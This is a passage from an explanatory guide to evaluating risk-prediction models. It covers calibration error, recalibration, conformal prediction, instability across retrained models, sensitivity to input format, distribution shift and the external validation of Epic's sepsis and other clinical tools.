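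Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator groups cases by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed share of events in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |observed share − average score|

For the table, this gives 0.038. The value is small even though the model overstates risk more than twofold, because most cases have a low risk and therefore a small absolute gap.

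ECE also depends on the number of groups. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that opposite errors can cancel within a wide group, while narrow groups contain so few cases that the measured error is mostly chance. Suppose a model's scores are exactly right and all close to 20%. With ten groups containing equal numbers of cases, a test set of 100 cases would still give an ECE of about 0.10 on average, and a test set of 10,000 would give about 0.01. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a closely related measure, that this bias becomes negligible only when there are few groups relative to the number of cases. ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same grouping and similar sample sizes.

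Every measure of calibration alone has a more basic problem. A model that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gives everyone the same score, so it cannot help anyone decide whom to treat. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers by a calibration index related to ECE, and the one with the best average rank ignored the inputs and predicted the overall frequency.

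Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores for events and non-events. They consider the O:E ratio and slope sufficient for a test on the population that supplied the training data. They advise against relying on significance tests such as Hosmer–Lemeshow, which may miss serious errors in a small sample and flag trivial ones in a very large one.

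A calibration plot needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events, and accept that smaller studies may have to rely on only the calibration intercept and slope. Even those estimates can be imprecise. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* tested a model on 328 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 85 of whom had the event. The slope was 1.27, but its 95% interval ran from 0.90 to 1.64, so the scores could have been slightly too extreme or far too moderate.

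### Recalibration

If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, the team can often correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Recalibration passes each score through a function fitted to cases with known outcomes. These cases must be separate from the training data, because an overfitted model looks better calibrated on its training data than it is on new cases.

| Method | What it changes | Data needed |
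|---|---|---|
| Re-anchoring | All odds, by a factor computed from two base rates | Local base rate only |
| Intercept updating | All odds, by a factor estimated from outcomes | Least outcome data |
| Temperature scaling | Spread of the scores (one number) | Little |
| Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling | Level and spread (two numbers) | More |
| Isotonic regression | Any pattern that never reverses the ranking | Preferably 1,000 cases or more |

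*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, offers re-anchoring to hospitals outside the ones that supplied its data:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) − logit(training base rate) + logit(local base rate)

If the model in the table came from a place where 8.2% of cases were events, this formula would turn its score of 20% into the correct 8%. But the formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the two places. The 2019 paper describes a model of coronary artery disease for which this was false. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to build the model and 44% of those in Innsbruck, Austria, so re-anchoring would have raised every score in Innsbruck. Yet the scores there were already too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63).

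Intercept updating estimates the correction from local outcomes, which avoids that assumption but requires events. With the 300 events in the table, the 95% interval for the factor of 2.9 runs from about 2.5 to 3.2. With 30 events, it would run from about 1.9 to 4.2, and the slope would be uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction. A sample of 100 cases at a 3% base rate has a 5% chance of containing no events. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), which simulates recalibration with 100 or 500 local cases, counts recalibration on such a sample as a failure.

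Logistic recalibration estimates both a and b in the earlier equation. Platt scaling is essentially the same method, though some versions use a model's raw output instead of the logit. Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, divides every logit by a single number. When there are two outcomes, a score of 50% always stays at 50%, so temperature scaling could not correct the model in the table, whose 50% scores correspond to a risk of 26%.

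Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls. It is flexible enough to fit noise in a small sample, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 cases. Isotonic regression can also assign a probability of exactly zero to something that later happens.

The simpler methods did better in the largest comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which ran nearly 2,000 experiments and judged each method by how much it improved the Brier score. Recalibration cannot add information to the original scores, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Smooth logistic methods did best on two-outcome problems. Methods that sort scores into bins often lowered the ECE while making the predictions worse overall.

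How much recalibration helped depended on the model. For image classifiers, leaving the scores unchanged beat fewer than 20% of the alternatives. For older kinds of models on tabular data, it beat about half of them, and the best recalibration methods beat only about 60%. Manokhin and Grønhaug similarly found that Platt scaling improved log-loss, another measure of probability error, in 49.8% of cases, and that recalibration often harmed models that were already strong. Part of the harm may come from holding back training data to fit the recalibration.

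*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reached a different result on data about customers leaving a telephone company, where isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. The models were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which distorts probabilities in an unusual way. This is one dataset, so logistic recalibration still seems the better starting point, but a team should compare the options on its own data.

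That comparison needs cases that were not used to fit the repair. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the errors an update is fitted to remove disappear automatically on the data used to fit it. It also shows that recalibration cannot fix errors among cases that share a score but differ in their inputs, like those from the two clinics above. Fixing those errors takes retraining or additional information. *ARMD-Predict* makes another mistake by choosing the recalibration method with the lowest ECE on the test set and then reporting that same ECE.

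A correction to a model's probabilities is also only known to work for the population that supplied its data. The model in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* had an almost perfect calibration intercept of 0.005 and slope of 1.007 at the hospital that developed it. At another hospital the intercept was 1.633, so the odds of a long stay after surgery were about five times those predicted. Differences in discharge policy may have been part of the reason, and the first hospital's data would not have shown them. Researchers often recommend recalibrating to local conditions, but *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that nobody has settled how local the data must be. Patients in London, for example, may resemble those in Paris more than those in North East England.

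### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers in place of a probability. For a target of 90%, one common version works as follows:

1. For each of n held-out cases, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
2. Sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose probability, subtracted from 1, is no greater than the cut-off.

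With 99 held-out cases, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If the cut-off is 0.7, each set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% gets the set "event", and one with a predicted risk of 50% gets both answers because the prediction is too uncertain to rule out either. Depending on the cut-off, a set can also be empty.

The method guarantees that the sets will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. This guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the ones that matter most. In the 10,000-case example, a method that always answered "no event" would be right 97% of the time but miss every event.

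*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. For one model, the sets of predicted outcomes contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 16.1% of those who died. Dividing the model's odds by four lowered the figure for deaths to 2.4%, and multiplying them by four raised it to 59.3%, while the AUROC stayed the same and overall coverage barely moved. The researchers could raise coverage among the deaths to about 91%, but the sets then contained both possible outcomes for 64% of patients, which gives staff no help.

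The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new ones could swap places without changing the statistics. A different hospital or a change in the base rate can break this assumption. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained models on tissue images from three clinics. Coverage met its target on similar images and fell short on images from two other clinics. Choosing a new cut-off with 1,000 images from those two clinics restored coverage, but labelling that many images at every site is a lot of work.

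The size of the loss in coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks before and during the covid-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not distinguish harmless shifts from disastrous ones.

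### The 2026 kidney-disease study

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, May 2026) combined these checks in one study. Eniolade trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) on a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade then recalibrated the classifiers and applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom had CKD.

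| | Indian test set (61 patients) | Boston (97 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.000–0.022 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Conformal coverage (target 90%) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

Eniolade then scored each classifier on eight criteria, worth two points each. Four classifiers received 4 points out of 16 and one received 2.

The collapse is too large to be due to chance, but the data can't show how such models would perform in a real deployment. The Boston patients came from a demonstration dataset meant for testing software. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. The sample also had only 23 cases of disease, far below the suggested minimum for a calibration plot. Eniolade acknowledges these limits and calls the exercise a stress test.

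The Indian results are weak evidence too. Sixty patients are very few for isotonic regression, and Eniolade chose the recalibrated version of each model by its ECE on the test set, as *ARMD-Predict* did.

Eniolade considers the difference in base rates the most direct cause of the high ECE in Boston, but it can explain only part of it. A model that gave every Boston patient the Indian base rate would have an ECE of about 0.39. An ECE of 0.76 results from telling all of them that they certainly have the disease. The models also ranked patients no better than chance, which is odd because Eniolade derived the Boston diagnoses from creatinine, a blood measurement that the models used as an input. A mismatch in how the two datasets were combined seems at least as likely a cause as the change of population.

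The checklist also has problems. Every classifier automatically received two points because the code was public. Logistic regression earned its other two points for giving every Boston patient a single answer, but only 23.7% of those answers were right. Exactly 23.7% of the patients had the disease, so the classifier had in effect called everyone ill. XGBoost had the best AUROC and ECE in Boston but the lowest total score, because it lost points for giving no answer more often.

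Eniolade fixed the cut-offs in advance, which prevents adjusting them to suit the results, but did not base them on the decision or the sample size. One criterion requires an ECE of at most 0.10. The model in the first table would pass with 0.038, even though it overstates risk more than twofold and has a worse Brier score than always predicting the base rate. Another criterion fails any model whose ECE differs between age groups by 0.05 or more, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups of 42 and 55 patients. Before adopting such a checklist, an organisation should work out how large an error would change its decisions and whether its sample is big enough to detect it.

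## Would the same case get the same answer from a retrained model?

Calibration describes groups of cases. A model may correctly predict that 20% of a group will have the event, while an equally accurate retrained version gives one member a 10% risk and another 35%. This instability matters most for people whose scores are near the threshold, because a small change in score then determines whether they receive a treatment or an inspection.

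The output for a case can change for three reasons even when the facts have not. The developer may have trained the model on a different sample of past cases. The developer may have used a different random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as a neural network's starting weights. Or staff may have recorded the facts in a different form, such as other units. A team can test each cause separately.

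| What changes | What stays the same | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of training cases | Learning method and settings | Retrain many times on resampled data and score the same test cases each time |
| Random seed | Training data, method and settings | Retrain many times with a new seed and score the same test cases each time |
| Form of the input | The finished model | Rewrite each test case in an equivalent form and compare the outputs |

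The usual way to resample is the bootstrap, in which the team draws cases at random from the training data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some cases then appear several times and others not at all. The team should also repeat every other step that used the data, such as choosing the inputs, because keeping those steps fixed would hide part of the variation.

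Both retraining tests require the training data and code, so an organisation that buys a model has to ask the vendor for the results. The organisation can check for itself whether changing the form of the input changes the answer.

### Interval width and flip rate

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures for a case that has a score from each of B retrained models. The prediction interval width is the range of the middle 95% of those scores:

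width = 97.5th percentile of the scores − 2.5th percentile of the scores

The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that put the case on opposite sides of the threshold. If k of the B models flag the case, then:

flip rate = k × (B − k) ÷ (B × (B − 1) ÷ 2)

Suppose five retrained models estimate a patient's risk at 7%, 9%, 11%, 12% and 16%, and the threshold is 10%. Three models flag the patient and two do not, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 possible pairs of models disagree, and the flip rate is 0.6.

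With many models, the flip rate cannot rise much above one half. If 100 models split evenly, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 0.505. A flip rate of 0.4 is therefore high, corresponding to 73 models giving one answer and 27 the other.

### Similar accuracy, different spread

Miller and Blume applied these measures to simulated cases with five inputs and known true risks. They retrained each model 100 times and scored the same 10,000 test cases each time. The table gives the interval width, in percentage points, for cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

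| Model | Accuracy (500 training cases) | New sample of 500 | New seed, 500 cases | New sample of 5,000 | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 73.4% | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 73.8% | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| One-layer neural network | 73.6% | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.0% | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

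The accuracies are within a point of each other, but with 500 training cases, the two-layer network's scores for such a case spanned 49 points, compared with 26 for standard logistic regression. With 5,000 training cases, the scores spanned 15 and 8 points, respectively.

In Miller and Blume's tables, the spread from changing only the seed of a two-layer network was a little over a quarter of the spread from resampling the training data with 500 cases, and about three-fifths with 5,000. These figures do not support their conclusion that the two cause about the same amount of variation in flexible networks. The two spreads were nearly equal only for logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in random order. This is one of the simpler models, and its sensitivity to the seed is avoidable, since the standard solver removed it entirely. Logistic regression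 of this kind has a single best solution, so the variation probably means that stochastic gradient descent stopped short of it.

Testing different seeds is still worthwhile for neural networks, because extra data may reduce the spread from the seed less than the spread from resampling. Going from 500 to 5,000 cases cut the two-layer network's spread from resampling by 69%, but its spread from the seed by only 32%.

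### When a wide spread changes no decisions

The threshold in the simulation was about 53%. For cases with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the flip rate with 500 training cases was 0.40 for the two-layer network and 0.30 for standard logistic regression. For cases with a true risk between 20% and 30%, the network's scores still spanned 41 points, but its flip rate was only 0.02 because most of those scores were below the threshold.

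Miller and Blume found a similar pattern in GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The neural networks' scores varied more than those of logistic regression, and they varied widely among high-risk patients. The decision threshold was about 7%, so much of this variation, such as a score moving between 30% and 50%, would not have changed a decision.

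*Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives the example of a child with a predicted risk of 20%, whose bootstrapped predictions ranged from 10% to 30%. Every value in that range is above the study's 8% threshold, so the child would always count as high-risk.

A decision can also be unstable when the interval is narrow. If a patient's scores range only from 9% to 11% and the threshold is 10%, the decision is close to a coin toss. An evaluator should therefore report both the interval and the flip rate, and report the flip rate separately for cases near the threshold. Most cases are far from the threshold, so the average flip rate can be low even when decisions near it flip often. A wide interval may also matter when no decision flips, for instance if a doctor tells a family the score or a hospital uses the scores to rank patients for scarce beds.

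### Why equally accurate models disagree

The general explanation is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers cannot tell these models apart by their test results, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one they get.

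In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed. They then adapted each copy 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers also measured how closely each model's treatment of male and female pronouns followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. An organisation that looked only at accuracy could have deployed any of these models without knowing how strongly it relied on gender.

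Medical statisticians were mainly concerned about small datasets. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, defined four levels of stability, from the average risk across a population down to the risk of one individual. They found that models were often considerably unstable, which led to miscalibration in new data, and advised developers to always check for instability. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, compared the models that other samples could have produced to a multiverse.

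Equally good models can give conflicting predictions for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured it in medical imaging by training 1,500 models, 50 for each combination of dataset and model design. The models in each combination differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

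In the main experiment, which used 1,000 of the models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their group. This result is weaker than it sounds, because some of the test sets were small. On breast ultrasound, with 156 test images, the best model of one design was wrong on 9.6% of them, and another model would have had to be wrong on 21.8% to be distinguishable from it. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the models were indistinguishable from the best on this test. That figure may be too low, because the best of 50 models owes part of its score to luck. Even so, some other models were indistinguishable from the best in every combination of design and dataset.

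The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. An image counts here even if only one model gives a different answer. The chance that two randomly chosen models disagree is much lower, about 0.4% and 11% for the same two combinations. These lower figures are a better guide to what happens when an organisation replaces one model with another.

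### Can a larger model be more stable?

Miller and Blume found that more flexible models were less stable, but Lockfisch and colleagues found that larger ones could be more stable. Accuracy explains much of the difference. Two models that both give the right answer must agree, so the more accurate models are, the less they can disagree.

Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of one image model, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points and stability hardly changed.

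Miller and Blume simulated outcomes from a logistic regression model, so a neural network could improve little on logistic regression, and its extra flexibility mostly added variation. Lockfisch and colleagues instead started from models already trained on a large collection of images. They also never resampled the training data, and resampling caused the most instability in Miller and Blume's simulation. It seems reasonable to expect a larger model to be more stable when it is clearly more accurate, but a team should measure this on its own data.

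Changing the model can change which people get inconsistent answers, even when overall stability stays the same. On chest X-rays, switching to the larger version did not improve accuracy, but for 5.2% of images it changed whether all models agreed.

### The same facts in another form

Retraining is not the only thing that can change a patient's score. A blood glucose level of 126 mg/dL is the same as 7.0 mmol/L, but a model that expects the first unit and receives the second will read a dangerously low value. To test for such problems:

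1. List the forms in which each input occurs at the site, including units, editions of diagnosis codes, date formats and the order of fields.
2. Convert the test cases from one form to another, and ask someone who knows the records to confirm that the meaning has not changed. A newer edition may split one diagnosis code into several, so some conversions are not exact.
3. Run both versions through the whole system, including the software that prepares the data.
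4. Count the cases whose decision changes, and find the cause of each change.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for pre-deployment evaluation, defines the perturbation flip rate as the number of changed decisions divided by the number of cases. By default, a system fails if its average rate is 5% or more. That seems too lenient for exact conversions, where every change is an error. In the example of 10,000 cases, a system could pass with almost 500 changed decisions, which is more than the number of events.

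In their demonstration on synthetic patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs, which changed up to 10.1% of decisions, and multiplied ages by 1.05 or 1.06. Changing a patient's age from 60 to 63 alters the information about the patient, not just its format. These tests usefully measure how sensitive a model is to measurement error, but they cannot show whether its decisions would stay the same after a change of units or codes. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen changes and recommend using ones that match the site.

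Column names and order don't affect a conventional model such as logistic regression, as long as the software matches the columns correctly. But column order can affect tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that developers train in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shuffled the columns of each dataset 15 times and compared the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was between 1.5 and 2.7 points, depending on the model, and the largest was about 8 points.

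Language models can be even more sensitive. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict a number from ten others. In one setting with ten worked examples in the prompt, renaming the columns changed the average error by 82%. After additional training on 4,000 cases, renaming them changed the error by only about 2%, though switching the data format could still change it by 24%. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

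More recent models can also answer equivalent versions of a problem differently. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight systems word problems in several equivalent forms. Mistral Small 4 answered 98% correctly in the original units but 70% after a conversion such as 2 m to 200 cm, and many of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. The same conversion did not reduce accuracy for three of the other four systems. Atta-Duncan also counted how often a system answered every version of a problem correctly, which is a stricter and more useful measure than average accuracy.

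All five systems in the study at first seemed to do badly on numbers in scientific notation, mostly because the scoring software could not read answers written like 8.23 × 10³. A team should therefore check its own test before attributing a changed answer to the model.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedies are to collect more training data and, where possible, to use a fitting method that does not depend on the random seed. Choosing a simpler model can also help, although it can miss real patterns. Miller and Blume argue that individual stability should be a main criterion for choosing between similarly accurate models. However, a stable model can still give the same wrong answer each time it is retrained.

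Another option is an ensemble, which averages the scores of many retrained models. In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) built ensembles of 200 neural networks for three medical datasets. The ensembles were the most stable models in the comparison, but they were harder to explain. In data from the Framingham heart study, some networks ranked blood pressure as the most important input and others ranked it last.

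Matijevic and Yau therefore propose training a single network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of bootstrapped networks. On GUSTO-I, this reduced the average distance from the median bootstrapped prediction from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points, with little change in AUROC. On the two smaller datasets, the distance fell from 8.8 to 5.7 points and from 9.2 to 7.1. The method still requires training about 200 networks first. The comparison is also biased in the method's favour, because the network is trained to match the same kind of bootstrapped predictions it is then measured against. A stronger test would be to train the new model on several separate samples and check whether the results agree.

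An ensemble can also abstain, answering only when all its members agree and passing other cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this made predictions more accurate, and usually more stable, but larger ensembles answered fewer cases. Staff need time to handle the unanswered cases, which may be the hardest.

Abstention cannot detect errors that all the models share, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. On the retinal scans, models of one design were wrong on about 12% of images on average, but two of them disagreed on only about 5%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 7%.

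### Does it matter if only one model is deployed?

A hospital normally uses one model at a time, and a conventional model gives the same inputs the same score every time. It is therefore fair to disregard the scores of models nobody deployed when judging overall performance. If a sound test shows that the chosen model catches 60% of events, the existence of other models does not change that figure.

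Organisations replace their models, and *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) treats retraining on new data and updating a model as routine. After an update, some people will get a different decision although nothing about them has changed, and staff may have to explain why. The flip rate estimates how many people will get a different decision.

The spread in predictions also matters for a model that is never retrained. If equally good models put a patient's risk anywhere from 20% to 60%, a single score of 40% is much less certain than it looks. Models with the same test results may also behave differently in new conditions, a problem called underspecification, so the choice between them may matter later.

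It is harder to settle whether arbitrary differences are unfair. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless some other right entitles the person to reasons. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients have such a right, but say the question needs more legal and ethical work. A moderate flip rate may be acceptable for a low-stakes decision that is easy to appeal. When the consequences are serious, cases near the threshold are good candidates for human review.

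### Two models of temperature

Žliobaitė describes two models that pass the usual checks and still disagree systematically. Both were linear models that estimated air temperature from different but partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors. Žliobaitė trained them on data from an early period and tested them on data from a later one. They had similar average errors, their prediction intervals were about equally well calibrated, and their performance fell at a similar rate as noise was added to the inputs.

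The gap between the two models' estimates changed with the true temperature. Random error would not produce this pattern, and Žliobaitė concludes that the models do not measure the same thing. This conclusion rests on one dataset and two models with deliberately different inputs, so it does not show how often ordinary retraining causes the problem. When the true values are known, a simpler way to detect the problem is to plot each model's errors against the true temperature. If the gap varies with temperature, at least one model's errors must vary with it too.

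Žliobaitė objects to treating the outputs of such models as measurements that people can compare over time, not to using the models for prediction or ranking. If a hospital tracks a patient's risk score for months and updates the model halfway through, a rise in the score may come from the new model rather than a change in the patient's health. Running both versions on the same patients before the switch would show how much the update alone changes the scores.

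## Will it work in the place and at the time it is used?

Most of the tests described so far draw their cases from the same source as the training data. An organisation that buys a model will use it on different people, with data recorded by different staff, often several years later. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Its effect on performance depends on what has changed.

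### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Example | Measures most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | A hospital treats more complicated patients | AUROC, sensitivity and specificity; calibration may survive |
| Base rate alone | Fraud becomes rarer but looks the same | PPV and calibration |
| Link between inputs and outcome | A new treatment saves patients whose test results used to mean a high risk of death | Calibration, and the AUROC if some inputs lose their value |
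| Recording practice | Staff stop filling in a field, or a laboratory changes its equipment | Any of them |

A change in the mix of cases can lower the AUROC without making any prediction worse. The model in the calibration example had an AUROC of 0.88 on 10,000 cases. If a specialist clinic saw only the 4,000 cases that score 5% or more, the AUROC would fall to 0.79, because the cases that were easiest to rank would be gone. Each remaining case would keep the same score and true risk. A lower AUROC at a new site therefore doesn't prove that the model is broken, although its ranking is less useful to staff there.

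Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one group of patients to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of prediction tools from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software. One tool predicts death within a year. At a cut-off of 45, it predicted 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer, but only 23% among people aged 65 or over living in the community. Its specificity was 70% in the first group and 98% in the second.

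If only the base rate changes, adjusting the model's probabilities to the new rate can correct them. A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome is often harder to fix, because the model may be relying on the wrong inputs.

Differences in how staff record data are easy to overlook because the patients may be the same. If nurses on a busy ward enter vital signs an hour late, a warning that depends on those readings also comes an hour late. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a model for children performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. The researchers point to local workflows and documentation patterns as well as differences between patients. Several such differences tend to occur together, and a single performance figure cannot separate their effects.

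### What each way of splitting the data can show

A random split assigns cases to the training and test sets by chance, so both sets have roughly the same mix of cases, base rate and recording habits. Testing on such a split can reveal overfitting, but not any of the shifts in the table.

Splitting by time means training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. A bank might train a fraud model on payments up to June and test it on payments from July onwards. This shows whether performance drops as customers and criminals change their behaviour, but only at that bank and only for changes that have already happened.

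With a split by site, developers train on all hospitals or branches but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each site has been the test set. The spread of the results gives a rough idea of how much performance might differ at a new site. It may understate this difference, because sites in one project often share a data format and a definition of the outcome.

External validation goes further by testing the model on data from an outside setting. The evidence is stronger when people other than the developers run the test. But a model that does well in one outside hospital may not do well in another, so an organisation also needs local validation, which tests the model on recent cases from the place where the organisation will use it.

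The place that matters may be as small as a single general practice. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* tested a model on patients from many practices. Even after the researchers had recalibrated it on the development data, 1.84 times as many falls occurred over ten years as the model predicted. The 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in individual practices, ran from 1.28 to 2.64. Multiplying every prediction by the average of 1.84 would still leave some practices with about 30% fewer falls than predicted and others with about 40% more.

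### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the outcome in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. In a well-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two US hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

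The network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same two hospital systems, but 0.82 on images from a third. A network could also identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the system helped predict disease because the base rates differed so much between systems. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

The lower result at the third system may also have other causes, such as different patients. But a random split of the pooled images could not have exposed the shortcut, because it works equally well in the training and test sets. An evaluator can look for such a shortcut by calculating the AUROC separately within each site, where knowing the site no longer helps, and then testing the model at a new site.

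### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

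Part of the gap comes from how the model was tested, not from the change of hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could be credited with recognising patients whom doctors were already treating.

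Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its timing but was not wrong. A hospital that wants early warnings needs a test like Michigan's, because an alert adds little when the patient is already being treated.

Epic said at the time that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is true, but the model would then miss even more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

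Later tests support the concern about timing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, using Epic's recommended cut-off of 6. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

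### Epic's tools across many sites

The clearest evidence that the site matters comes from a study of nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues obtained the results from the study's researchers. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals and was lowest in the two where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions.

Patel and colleagues combined these results with others in a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools. The table shows the five tools that more than one study tested.

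| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did about as well on average as Epic had reported. The other four did worse. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups, such as patients with covid-19 or those receiving antibiotics at home, so the table partly reflects hospitals' use of a general tool for special populations.

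A hospital should pay more attention to the range across sites than to the pooled figure. The sepsis model's pooled figure is 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but that interval describes the average over all sites. A rough calculation from the 11 individual results suggests that a new hospital could see anything from about 0.50, which is chance, to 0.80. Patel and colleagues therefore advise hospitals at least to run a tool silently before using it, and to budget for local validation and monitoring.

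Epic replied that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company said that its current sepsis model can be adapted locally and had undergone independent validation at four health systems. It added that local validation was consistent with its guidance. The point about versions is fair, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model as of August 2025.

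### The second version at four health systems

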